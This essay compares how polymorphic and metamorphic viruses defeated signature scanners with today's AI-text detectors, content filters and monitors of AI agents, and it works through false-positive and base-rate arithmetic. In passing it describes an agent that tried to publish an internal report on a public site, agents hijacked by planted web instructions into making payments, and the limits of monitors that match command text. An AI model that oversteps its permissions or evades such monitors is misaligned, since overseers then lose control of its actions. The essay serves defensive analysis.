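# What the History of Polymorphic Viruses Suggests About Detecting AI Outputs

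## What is compared: surface features, content and behavior

A polymorphic virus is a computer virus that looks different in each file it infects but does the same thing in all of them. Such viruses spread in the early 1990s, when antivirus programs still worked mainly by searching files for known strings of bytes, and antivirus makers responded by running suspect programs and watching what happened. Schools, publishers and software companies now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. They want to recognize text that a language model wrote, keep models from giving dangerous answers, and catch AI systems that take harmful actions. Some of their tools examine how an output looks, as the early virus scanners did, and others examine what a system does. The virus history suggests that checks on appearance will soon stop working and that checks on behavior will last longer, but how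 well this applies depends on how much AI outputs have in common with viruses.

The question is practical because the same models now both write and act. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, change files, send mail or make payments. In August 2026, Anthropic began moving customers of its coding agent from approving actions by hand to an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported that 56% of survey respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents already let some changes reach live systems without human review, or plan to within a year. The figure was 75% in the previous month's survey.

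*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the eventual winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI, though the accusation did not stick. Granta, which published the story, investigated by asking the model Claude whether AI had written it, and was widely mocked for it.

### The tools

The oldest tool is the signature, a fixed byte sequence that identifies a known virus in a file. According to course notes from Rutgers University, analysts make a signature by running a captured virus in a closed environment, finding a sequence of bytes that seems unique to it, and adding those bytes to the scanner's database. If twenty bytes occur in one virus and nowhere else, a file that contains them almost certainly carries the virus. The method gives few false alarms, and it works as long as the bytes don't change.

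Bytes and word choice are surface features, which are properties of how an output looks that can change while the output still does its job. For example, "The firm bought a warehouse" and "the company purchased a storage building" mean the same thing but share almost no words. An invariant is what must stay the same, or appear at some point, for the defender's target to work. The Rutgers notes give the example of a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. Its author can rearrange the code, but the program still has to read the keyboard.

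An AI-text detector is a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it. For example, a teacher can paste in an essay and get back a label such as "AI-generated". A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer places in an output when the model generates it, so that a matching detector can find it later. In one common design for text, the model slightly favors certain words, and the detector checks whether those words appear more often than expected by chance (Srinivasan, 2024, *Detecting AI fingerprints*).

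A content filter is a classifier that blocks requests to a model, or the model's answers, because of what they contain, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Agent monitoring means watching what an AI system does with tools, including the commands it runs, the files it changes, and the network calls and transactions it makes. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

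### Origin, content and conduct

People use AI-text detectors and watermarks to determine where an output came from, content filters to determine what it contains, and agent monitoring to determine what a system does. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. An essay on photosynthesis is harmless whoever wrote it, but submitting it may break a school's rules if a model wrote it. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous whether a chemist or a model wrote them. An action can also look innocent as text but have a serious effect. Anthropic points out that sending code to a team's private repository is routine, while sending the same code to a public one is a leak.

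Official guidance on AI-generated media deals mostly with origin. According to Baker McKenzie's summary of the US government report NIST AI 100-4, "synthetic content detection" covers techniques for classifying whether a given piece of content is synthetic, including searching for metadata or watermarks. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) distinguishes attribution (which kind of source best explains the text) from authentication (what connects the work to a particular person) and compliance (whether the person worked under the permitted conditions). A student can be the real author of an essay and still have used forbidden help. A detector's score is evidence about attribution, and concluding that a student broke the rules requires further evidence.

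Attribution becomes unclear when people and models share the work. A writer might take an outline from a model and write every sentence, or supply the argument and let the model draft it. Desai and colleagues therefore judge a document's prose (its wording) separately from its ideas (the claims, events and organization its author chose).

### Waiting for the act

Antivirus makers used byte signatures as a proxy for behavior, since a file containing certain bytes could be expected to do certain damage. When the bytes began to vary, defenders could still examine the behavior itself. A virus has to copy itself to spread, and has to delete, encrypt or send something to do harm. A defender who cannot recognize a file can therefore run it, preferably in a simulated computer where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. The pressure to work this way continues. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues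 (2026), in *FDM*, cite a count by the AV-TEST Institute, a German testing laboratory, of more than 30 million new malicious or unwanted programs in the first half of 2026.

A finished essay has no later behavior for a detector to observe, and it can inform a reader or earn a grade without ever revealing its author. Schnell contrasts this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges written messages with an unseen respondent and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Turing's questioner can follow up on a strange answer, but a detector has only the essay's fixed words and cannot observe the writing process. An instructor can still ask the student why a certain example is there. Schnell recommends this sort of evidence, but it comes from a new experiment and concerns what the student understands, not any behavior of the essay.

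Origin may, however, leave traces deeper than wording, which would remain even if a writer changed every sentence. Desai and colleagues tested something close to this, using stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. In a small sample, Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the ideas as a model's 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time, so the ability is far from general. The result means that less of a text is "surface" than one might assume. It does not quite give the defender an invariant, though, because someone can replace the ideas that are recognizably a model's and still have a story that works.

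AI agents are much more like viruses. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) write in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that "a hijacked agent has to act through its tools." An attacker who plants instructions in a web page to make an agent send money gains nothing until the agent makes the payment. But the parallel is imperfect because the payment is itself the harm, so waiting for the agent to act helps only if the check comes before the payment goes through. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues study audit sessions after they have ended, while the classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* judges actions before they execute.

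The other complication is that actions also have surface features. An agent can delete the same files with a plain command or from inside a longer script. Anthropic therefore instructs its classifier to look past the text of a command and judge the action's real effect. A monitor that only matched command text against a list would have the same weaknesses as a signature scanner.

Content filters fall somewhere in between. A dangerous answer has to give usable information to the person who asked, so the filter does receive something harmful to detect. But the wording around that information can vary a great deal, and the filter cannot observe what the person then does with it.

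### False alarms, misses and base rates

All of these tools make two kinds of error. A false positive is an innocent item that the tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. A false negative is an item that the tool should flag but misses, such as an AI-written essay that passes as human or a harmful action that goes through. The chance that a flag is correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are AI-written or harmful.

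Suppose a detector catches 97% of what it looks for, has a false positive rate of 1%, and is used on two different piles. The 97% is realistic for text, since Desai and colleagues found that both Pangram 4.1, a commercial AI-text detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught that share of fully AI-written documents. The 1% is a round figure.

| | Essays | Agent runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 10,000 | 100,000 |
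| AI-written, or harmful | 1,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 970 | 97 |
| Missed | 30 | 3 |
| Innocent but flagged | 90 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 92% | about 9% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. What differs is that one essay in ten is by AI and only one agent run in a thousand is harmful, so the innocent runs, simply by being so many, produce ten false alarms for each true one. Abbasi and colleagues give the general formula. With base rate p, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

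p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

When p is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. Raising the detection rate for agent runs from 97% to 100% would increase that share only from 8.9% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would increase it to about 91%.

The reliability of a flag on an essay also depends on how many essays are written by AI. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and AI essays. If half the essays are by AI, 95% of its flags are right, but if only 1% are, the figure drops to about 16%. A teacher who does not know how many students use AI therefore cannot tell how likely a flag is to be right.

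When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer installation that logs a million records a day, with two break-ins that touch ten records each. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would react to the alarms at that rate. The chance of a false alarm also depends on whether a monitor judges single actions or whole runs. If it judges single actions and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, an innocent run of 50 actions has roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

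For text, a false positive rate of 1% is now too pessimistic an assumption, at least under good conditions. Srinivasan judged in 2024 that even 1% was unlikely to be good enough for education or spam detection. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 9,687 English documents written by people. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, a rate of about 0.01%, and Pangram 4.1 flagged none. At 0.01%, about one student in the essay example would be wrongly accused, instead of 90. Rates are higher on messier material. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors to a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text and then measured higher rates on actual web pages, apparently because site templates triggered the detectors.

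For agents, a 1% false positive rate can be optimistic. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested how well three models could tell whether an agent had made a decision that its user should hear about, and their false positive rates ranged from 12% to 88%. Blocking plainly destructive commands is easier than making that judgment. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% for one system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' coding agents. The same system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. If one action in a thousand were harmful, about one flag in six would be correct at those rates.

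Harmful conduct may well be rarer than that. In *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, Tarre (2026) reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of agent runs at OpenAI. A monitor that alerts so rarely cannot have a high false positive rate at that level of severity, but the number of alerts doesn't show how much harmful conduct it misses.

False alarms also have very different consequences in the two settings. A wrongly flagged essay can lead to a misconduct case. When Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually just retries once and finds another way to do the task. It is acceptable for most of an agent monitor's flags to be wrong if each error only causes a retry, but not if a human analyst has to review every flag.

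Misses are harder to measure than false positives, and for text this is again because an essay does not show who or what wrote it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could check false positives on essays written before the release of ChatGPT, which were safely human. It could not estimate misses, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. False positives also depend on the human writing being tested, while misses depend on the model that produced the text.

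*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, while the share of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed depended strongly on which version of a model had rewritten them. A new model can therefore raise the miss rate without causing more false alarms. New polymorphic viruses had the same effect on signature scanners, which stopped finding the virus but raised no more false alarms than before.

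## The historical record: how polymorphic viruses defeated signatures

Signature scanners later began to raise more false alarms, when antivirus makers tried to catch disguised viruses with shorter and looser patterns. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) traces the contest from the first scanners to the method that brought polymorphic viruses under control. The account is expert, but Nachenberg had a stake in the subject as an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec who had developed the scanning system it was then promoting.

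### Searching whole files, then likely places

The first viruses that infected program files made exact copies of themselves, so one signature was enough to find every copy. Early antivirus programs opened each program file and searched it from beginning to end for every signature on their list. This became slow on 4.77-megahertz computers as the list grew to hundreds of signatures.

Antivirus makers sped up the search by looking only where viruses were likely to be. Most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a file, and almost all were smaller than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could find the great majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. A later shortcut used the entry point, the first instruction a computer carries out when a program starts. Almost all file viruses took over this spot to guarantee that they would run. A scanner could therefore start at the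 entry point, follow any instruction that jumped elsewhere, and search only the place where the jumps ended.

Entry-point scanning already relied on something a virus could not easily do without, because a virus has to get control of the computer to spread. But the scanner still searched for fixed bytes at the entry point.

### The same instructions, shifted by a letter

Virus writers responded with the encrypted virus, which has two parts. The body, which copies the virus and does any damage, is scrambled. A short decryption routine in front of the body unscrambles it when the program starts, then runs it. Most encrypted viruses used a new key (the value that determines the scrambling) for each infection, so the body looked different in every file.

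Nachenberg explains this with a notepad that lists the steps for sending a fax: insert the document, dial the number, press SEND and wait. Someone "infects" the notepad by replacing the first line with an instruction to skip to the bottom of the page, where they add lines that read "VIRUS instructions". A scanner that searches for the word VIRUS will detect the infection.

In the encrypted version, every letter of the added lines moves one place forward in the alphabet, so VIRUS becomes WJSVT. The line above them is an instruction to shift each letter back by one. In a second copy, the letters move two places, so VIRUS becomes XKTWU, and the instruction is to shift back by two. Anyone who follows either notepad carries out the same instructions, but the two scrambled words differ in every position.

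The instruction to shift the letters back barely changes. Its counterpart in a real virus is the decryption routine, and antivirus makers began taking their signatures from that. In most encrypted viruses the routine was distinctive enough for this to work, and many analysts could name a virus just by reading its routine.

### Why short signatures raised false alarms

Decryption routines were small, which left little material for a signature. Most contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, and Nachenberg reports that the risk of error grew as signatures shrank. A scanner could flag a clean program, or it could find an infection but misidentify the virus. Misidentification also did harm, because a repair designed for one virus can be wrong for another.

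If the bytes in programs were random, ten would be enough for a signature, since the chance of a given ten-byte sequence at any one position would be about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. But program code is full of repeated patterns. Loops that read a byte, change it and write it back are common, and an innocent program that unpacks compressed data may contain one that closely resembles a virus's decryption routine.

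Even long search patterns sometimes caused false alarms. Virus Bulletin (1992), a trade journal that printed 24-byte patterns for its subscribers, reported that its pattern for the Penza virus had caused IBM's scanner to flag the standard DOS program for formatting disks. This happened when the scanner's "mutants" option was on.

Antivirus makers found a good remedy for encrypted viruses. When a scanner matched a doubtful signature, it tried to undo the encryption, assuming the virus used one of a few simple schemes. In the notepad example, this would mean trying each of the 25 possible shifts until the word VIRUS appeared. The scanner could then confirm the infection from the virus's long, constant body. Researchers called the technique "x-raying", and it often worked because so many viruses used weak encryption.

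### Polymorphic viruses arrive

A polymorphic virus varies the decryption routine as well. It carries a mutation engine, which is code that writes a new routine for each infection. In the notepad, the line about shifting letters back would be worded differently each time but have the same effect. The engine cannot make changes at random, because most random changes to a program make it crash, and a crash would expose the virus. Each new routine has to be different and still work. Nachenberg writes that some engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of routines.

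According to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, a history by the British company Dr. Solomon Software, the first polymorphic virus was 1260, which Mark Washburn created in 1990. (The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) identifies Flip, which appeared in July 1990, as the first.) The longest search string that would match every copy of Washburn's first few viruses was two bytes long. A given pair of bytes appears in about 12% of random 8-kilobyte stretches of data, so a scanner that relied on it would flag many clean files.

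Defenders had to write a small program that used logical tests to decide whether a file's opening bytes could be one of the possible decryption routines. Many vendors couldn't do this, because they had been taking their search strings from Virus Bulletin, IBM's scanner or a competitor's product. Two years later, many products still missed Washburn's viruses. Those that detected them gave more false alarms than they had with 24-byte strings, because a test broad enough to cover so many forms could also match an uninfected file.

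Washburn's viruses hardly spread. The first polymorphic virus to become widespread was Tequila, in April 1991. The next chapter of the same history, *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, reports that a few scanners could detect it by May, but that not all the major ones could do so reliably until September. So for about five months, a user's protection depended on which product they had bought.

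In January 1992 a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that other writers could attach to their own viruses to make them polymorphic. Virus writers no longer had to know how to build the disguise themselves. Kaspersky's *Year 1992*, from the Russian antivirus company's encyclopedia, calls it the first polymorphic generator. More engines followed, and *1993 Polymorphics and Engines* calls their growing number the main development of 1993.

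### How many misses are too many

The better antivirus laboratories quickly shipped detectors that found between 90% and 99% of files infected by viruses that used the Mutation Engine, and later shipped ones that found them all, according to *1992 Michelangelo*, the Solomon history's chapter on that year. Other companies did worse. *Hunting for Metamorphic* describes tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%.

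Misses like these were serious because viruses multiply. When a user cleans a computer, the overlooked copies start a new outbreak, and the next cleaning misses those copies again, along with some of the new ones. If each outbreak infects every clean file, a scanner with a 10% miss rate leaves undetected infections in more than half the files after seven rounds of infection and cleaning. With a 1% miss rate, this takes 69 rounds. The user sees fewer infected files each time and believes that the virus is dying out. An essay that a detector misses doesn't produce more essays, so a miss rate that was unacceptable for a virus scanner may be tolerable for an AI-text detector.

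In September 1992, Virus Bulletin described a dispute over how reliably scanners had to detect Mutation Engine viruses. One side held that a scanner had to catch every form of a virus, because a single missed file could reinfect the machine. The other thought a detection rate of 99% or even less was adequate, since a handful of flagged files would be enough to prompt the owner to delete every program and restore clean copies. The second argument has some merit. If ten files are infected and the scanner misses each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance that it flags none is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. But this approach works only if owners respond to a few flags by replacing every program.

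The journal's technical editor, Fridrik Skulason, took the stricter view. He generated slightly more than a million files disguised by the engine and ran the scanner F-PROT on them overnight. It detected them all. Virus Bulletin asked whether a million was enough for an engine with billions of possible forms. If the files were a random sample, the number of forms doesn't matter much, and no misses in a million means that the true miss rate is probably below about three in a million.

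The Mutation Engine was less of a threat than many had feared. The Christian Science Monitor reported in May 1992 that many scanners could not find the first virus to use it, but also that researchers had learned to recognize the engine itself. Sharing the engine made viruses easier to disguise, but it also meant that a scanner that could detect one of them could detect the others fairly easily. Virus writers noticed, and only a dozen or two viruses ever used the engine, according to the Solomon history.

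### Why a detector for each virus did not scale

Until the mid-1990s, antivirus companies handled the harder polymorphic viruses one at a time. A trained analyst took each virus apart, worked out what sort of decryption routines its engine produced, and wrote a program to recognize them. *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996), which Nachenberg wrote for Symantec's customers, says this work could take days or months for a single virus.

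It puts polymorphic viruses at about 5% of the more than 8,000 viruses then known, or roughly 400. Analyzing them at one day each, the most favorable case, would occupy one analyst for more than a year and a half of working days. Only 20 of them were spreading among users in mid-1996, up from 16 a year earlier, though two of the 20 were among the most common viruses of any kind. Nachenberg says that many companies could not spare engineers for so small a minority of viruses.

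The detectors also had technical drawbacks. Each used its own method, separate from the main scanner, and often slowed the whole product down. Different engines sometimes produced similar decryption routines, so a detector could name the wrong virus. The more complex engines produced such varied routines that it was often hard to tell a decryption routine from part of a legitimate program. Analysts were putting more and more work into describing the part of the virus that its author had designed to vary.

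### Generic decryption

Generic decryption lets the decryption routine run, whatever its form. According to Symantec's paper, the method depends on three assumptions: a polymorphic virus encrypts its body, must decrypt it before it can work, and does so as soon as the infected program starts.

The scan proceeds as follows:

1. The scanner loads the suspect file into a simulated computer, which is software that imitates a processor and its memory.
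2. The simulated processor carries out the program's instructions, beginning at the entry point. If the file is infected, these instructions soon lead to the decryption routine, which unscrambles the virus body in the simulated memory.
3. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of memory that the program has changed, because a newly decrypted body would be there. It searches them for ordinary signatures.
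4. If a signature matches, the scanner reports the virus by name. If none does, a control module decides whether to let the program run longer or to give up and move on to the next file.

The virus thus decrypts itself for the scanner. This works however complicated the encryption is or however strange the routine looks, as long as the simulation runs the routine correctly.

Deciding when to stop is hard because most files on most computers are clean, and a clean program never reveals a virus however long it runs. Nachenberg estimates that running each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but scanning a disk with 1,000 programs would then take about three and a half days. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but a virus could escape detection by starting with enough instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg compares the problem to Alan Turing's proof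 that no program can always determine whether another will finish. Antivirus makers needed a rule that worked well enough in practice, and in 1997 they did not agree on one.

Some scanners used rules of thumb about what viruses do. In one scheme that Symantec describes, the scanner assumes at the start that each file has a 10% chance of being infected, raises or lowers that figure as the program runs, and stops if the figure reaches zero. For example, a program that makes calculations and throws away the results looks suspicious, so the scanner runs it for longer. Symantec warns, however, that a set of rules tuned to detect 500 viruses might miss 10 of them after a change meant to catch five new ones.

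Symantec's scanner, Striker, kept a separate profile of each known polymorphic virus and mutation engine. Suppose one virus's profile lists behaviors A, B and C during decryption, a second lists A, B and D, and a third lists B, D and E. If a program does A, the scanner rules out the third virus but keeps running the program because the other two are still possible. It stops when no candidates are left. An analyst could add a profile for a new virus without changing the old ones.

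According to Nachenberg, several antivirus companies adopted generic decryption in the two years before 1997. The basic idea is older. Kaspersky's *Year 1990* says that in 1992 Eugene Kaspersky developed a processor emulator to decode polymorphic viruses.

### What the new method gained, and what it still matched

With generic decryption, an analyst could update a scanner for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months. Nachenberg bases this claim on the industry's experience and gives no measurements. Updates were faster because the analyst no longer had to describe every routine an engine might produce, and could take a signature from the constant body as if the virus had no disguise. Virus writers often spent weeks or months building an elaborate engine, so disguising a virus now took more work than detecting it, at least for the polymorphic viruses of the time.

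Generic decryption looks for sequences of code, as earlier signature scanning did, but it looks in memory after the virus has decrypted itself. Popular accounts tend to say that signatures failed and were replaced by something else. The security company CrowdStrike, for instance, explains that polymorphic viruses can be hard for traditional methods to detect because they mutate, and that traditional software looks for sequences of code within the file. This is true of a scanner that reads only the file on disk.

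Generic decryption is therefore different from behavioral detection, which judges software by what it does when it runs. A generic decryption scanner does observe some behavior, such as discarded calculations, but only to decide how long to keep the program running. It flags the program only when known bytes appear. False alarms also fell because the constant body again provided long signatures, which let the scanner identify the exact virus. However, the method required an analyst to have seen the virus before. A new virus with an unfamiliar body could decrypt itself while the scanner was observing it and still match no signature. Antivirus makers began using behavioral detection seriously later, and it brought different problems.

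Nachenberg acknowledged that the method had limits. A simulated processor might handle some instructions differently from certain real processors, so a virus could run on a victim's older computer but fail to decrypt in the simulation. Simulating every major type of processor would mean running each file about 20 times, which was far too slow. Symantec's paper also discusses viruses that decrypt themselves only on some occasions, or only after the user has done something that never happens inside a simulated computer. In all these cases, the constant body still appears on the victim's machine but not in the simulation, so the scanner can't detect it.

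A few viruses that resisted generic decryption already existed in 1996. Antivirus makers could still write detectors for them by hand, but this was manageable only while there were few of them. Nachenberg warned that resistant viruses might be no harder to write than the ones generic decryption could catch.

### Four conditions

Signatures failed because a virus could change how its code looked and still function, because the change took little effort, and because virus writers could test their viruses against the scanners before releasing them. Defenders recovered because something constant still appeared once the virus ran.

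1. Function survives a change of surface. Both scrambled notepads lead to the same instructions, and every copy of a polymorphic virus does the same thing. Virus writers needed a way to change the bytes that reliably left the function alone, and encryption gave them one.

2. Change is cheap. Building a mutation engine could take months, but once it existed, each new disguise cost its author nothing. Engines that writers shared brought the cost down for people who could not have built one. The defenders' costs mattered too, because hand-written detectors took days or months while the virus changed with every infection. The Mutation Engine shows a limit to this, since writers who all used the same cheap disguise became easier to catch together.

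3. The evader can try the detector first. Antivirus programs were on sale to anyone, and Virus Bulletin printed its search patterns, so a virus writer could find out what a scanner looked for. The direct evidence is thinner here than for the other conditions. Virus Bulletin lists one variant of a known virus that differed from the original by a single instruction, "probably to avoid detection by a particular scanner", though the journal's own pattern still caught it. A polymorphic virus might have evaded signatures even if its author had never seen a scanner, but access to one let the author check before releasing it.

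4. An invariant still appears later. The virus had to restore its constant body before it could spread, and defenders arranged to be watching when it did. Both parts of this were necessary. Metamorphic viruses, which rewrite the body itself instead of encrypting it, later removed the constant bytes, while a virus that stayed dormant in the simulation kept them but hid them from the scanner. Timing mattered as well: the simulated computer exposed the virus before it could infect a real file.

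## The historical record: what happened after antivirus turned to behavior

A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole body for each infection. It has no constant core hidden under encryption, so a scanner won't find a familiar string of bytes however long it runs the program. Péter Ször and Peter Ferrie of Symantec analyzed several of these viruses in *Hunting for Metamorphic*, a paper printed in 2003, and found that some changed much more than others.

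Win95/Regswap, which appeared in December 1998, used the same instructions in every copy but changed which of the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots) they used. A search pattern with a few blanks could still match it. Win32/Ghost, from May 2000, shuffled its ten blocks of code, which allowed 3,628,800 different orders. The blocks themselves stayed the same, so ordinary search strings still worked. Zperm, from June 2000, scattered jumps through its code, added and removed filler, and sometimes replaced an instruction with an equivalent one, so no search string could find it in a file or in memory.

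Ször and Ferrie looked for something that a virus could not change however freely it rewrote its own code, and they found it in the virus's calls to the operating system. A virus has to make these calls to open a file or write to a disk, and the operating system accepts them only in a fixed form. Evol, a virus from July 2000, hid even its constant data behind changing instructions, but it had to assemble the real values just before passing them to Windows. A scanner that ran Evol in a simulated computer could pause at that moment and read them.

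Adding this kind of detection for one difficult virus could slow a scanner by 5% to 15%, even if the virus had never spread outside researchers' collections. Most products still sometimes missed ACG, a metamorphic DOS virus, although Virus Bulletin regularly used it in tests. Some scanners used shortcuts. For example, the virus Zmist could leave a difference of at least 32 kilobytes between the size of part of a file on disk and its size in memory, and a scanner could look for that difference. But legitimate compressed programs often had it too.

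Ször and Ferrie expected metamorphic viruses to be one of the great challenges of the decade, but a cruder method became the larger problem. Malware authors kept their mutation engines on their own servers and sent out freshly altered files, sometimes a different one for each victim. Analysts could no longer take the engine apart, because it never reached a victim's machine. A signature for one of these files protected almost nobody, since only a few people might ever receive that file. AV-TEST's count for the first half of 2026 works out to over 165,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day.

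### What the newer methods observe

Antivirus makers responded with several methods. *The evolution of technologies used to detect malicious code*, an undated overview on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, separates what a tool observes from how strictly it matches those observations. A tool can collect bytes, single actions or long sequences of actions, then either compare them with an exact sample or add up many weak signs. Matching an exact list of actions, like matching an exact string of bytes, gives few false alarms but finds only malware that an analyst has already studied. To catch new threats, a tool that switches from bytes to behavior must also match more loosely, which flags more innocent programs.

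Heuristics are rules of thumb for finding malware that nobody has studied yet. A heuristic scanner might give a program points for scrambled contents, a missing publisher's name and an attempt to add itself to the list of programs that Windows runs at startup, then raise an alarm when the total passes a limit. The first two signs are surface features, and the third is an action.

To judge a file's reputation, a security company collects reports from millions of computers about which files they hold, where the files came from and when each one first appeared. A program that has been on a million computers for two years without trouble is probably safe, while one that appeared an hour ago on a single machine may not be. This made variation a handicap for malware, because a file that differs for every victim is always new and rare. But a program that a small company wrote last week for its own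 staff is also new and rare, so it can look suspicious too.

A behavior blocker intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and refuses the dangerous ones. If a supposed photo viewer starts encrypting every document in a folder, the blocker can stop it after the first few files, whatever its bytes look like. But by then the program is running on a real computer. Securelist describes a general trade-off in which checking bytes is safe, because nothing has to run, but easy to evade, while watching a live system is riskier but hard to evade.

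Endpoint detection and response (EDR) uses software on each computer, or "endpoint", to record which programs start, what started them, which files they change and which addresses they contact. The software sends this record to a central system that looks for suspicious sequences. Opening a document is normal, and so is running a script that downloads a file. But if a document launches a script that downloads a program, and the program then reads the user's saved passwords, the sequence warrants investigation. An analyst who learns of a new attack can also search the record to check whether it has already happened.

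### Malware that stays quiet in the laboratory

Viruses that stayed dormant in a simulated computer had already hampered generic decryption, and they hampered behavioral detection too. Some viruses copied themselves only on certain days. *Hunting for Metamorphic* gives the example of a laboratory that tests a few thousand samples on a Sunday, when the virus is active only from Monday to Friday. W32/Magistr infected nothing without a working internet connection. A simulation can fake a connection, but then it has to respond to the virus's requests. If the virus looks up an address that its author invented, the scanner cannot determine the correct response. Ször and Ferrie concluded that some viruses would evade detection in any emulated environment, however good.

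Later malware often checks for signs of a test environment and does nothing harmful if it finds them. The main danger is that a laboratory then declares the file clean and people run it on real machines. Defenders can make their test machines look more like ordinary ones, though attackers can keep finding new differences. Defenders can also keep watching the file after it reaches a user's computer, where the malware eventually has to act.

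The checks themselves can give malware away. Securelist points out that a program may contain special commands to defeat emulation, and that a scanner can treat those commands as a reason to stop it before it runs. An ordinary accounting program has little cause to find out whether it is in a simulation. (Some legitimate programs do check, for instance to prevent copying, so this sign also produces false alarms.)

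### Intruders who bring no malware

An intruder with a stolen password may not need malware at all. TechBriefly (2026), in an article on CrowdStrike's findings, reports that 82% of detections involved no malware. The figure covers only what CrowdStrike, a security vendor, detected, so the share among all break-ins could be quite different. Even so, a scanner that examines only files would have nothing to find in many of these cases.

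SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a June 3 intrusion that the security company Huntress investigated. The intruder logged in remotely with stolen credentials, ran a script that listed the network's users, computers and groups, and took data out through legitimate cloud tools. A language model had apparently written the script as a one-off, so a traditional signature was useless against it. Huntress noticed several signs that a model had written it, including a placeholder server name and excessively colorful output. Most of the other steps are ones a system administrator might take in routine work.

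In cases like this, an invariant helps the defender less because legitimate activity shares it. A thief has to copy the data, but employees copy data too. In 1991, no legitimate program had a reason to contain the body of the Tequila virus, but a defender who watches for copying has to judge whether an employee normally copies that much at that time of day, and will often be wrong.

### Trillions of events

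Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) shows how much material such a defender has to sort through. The company recorded 11.8 trillion events in one two-week period. It reduced these in stages, using simple matching, rules that connect related events, trained classifiers and the removal of duplicates. This left 81,573 high or critical alerts, about one for every 145 million events and fewer than 50 for the average organization. One real attack Sophos found among them involved malware that steals information such as passwords.

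Sophos reports that close to one in ten billion events leads to a critical investigation after human review. At that base rate, a single detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent events would raise about ten million false alarms for each real threat. This is the problem Axelsson described in 1999, on a much larger scale. Defenders combine many detectors, then pay people to review what is left. According to Sophos, Kaspersky's monitoring service processed about 400,000 alerts in 2025 and escalated 39,000 for further investigation. These are all vendors' figures, and because they count alerts, they don't show whether the filtering discarded any real attacks.

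### When the monitor does the damage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The update contained new patterns of behavior for CrowdStrike's monitoring software to look for. One of them required the software to examine a 21st value when it had only 20, so the software read past the end of its data and crashed.

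The error crashed the whole computer, rather than just one program as it usually would, because CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, the core of Windows. Security companies run their software there so that it can monitor the whole system and is hard for malware to switch off. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them one by one.

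Signature scanners have caused similar harm. In April 2010, a McAfee antivirus update wrongly flagged an essential Windows file as a virus, which left many Windows XP computers restarting repeatedly. The 2010 accident came from a false positive and the 2024 one from a programming error, but both happened after a company changed its detection patterns on a very large number of machines at once. Behavioral detection still required frequent updates, and a monitor with enough power to stop any program can also crash the whole computer.

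### Why signatures stayed

According to *Hunting for Metamorphic*, neither behavior blocking nor integrity checking, which looks for unexpected changes to files, became as popular as scanning. Ször and Ferrie thought that people had dismissed these methods too quickly after some old DOS viruses beat them. Securelist calls signature detection the oldest and most reliable technology, and says all antivirus software still used it when its overview appeared. Signatures were no longer the main method by then, but no other method could remove known threats with so little computing power. It therefore makes sense to check signatures first and save the slower methods for the remaining threats.

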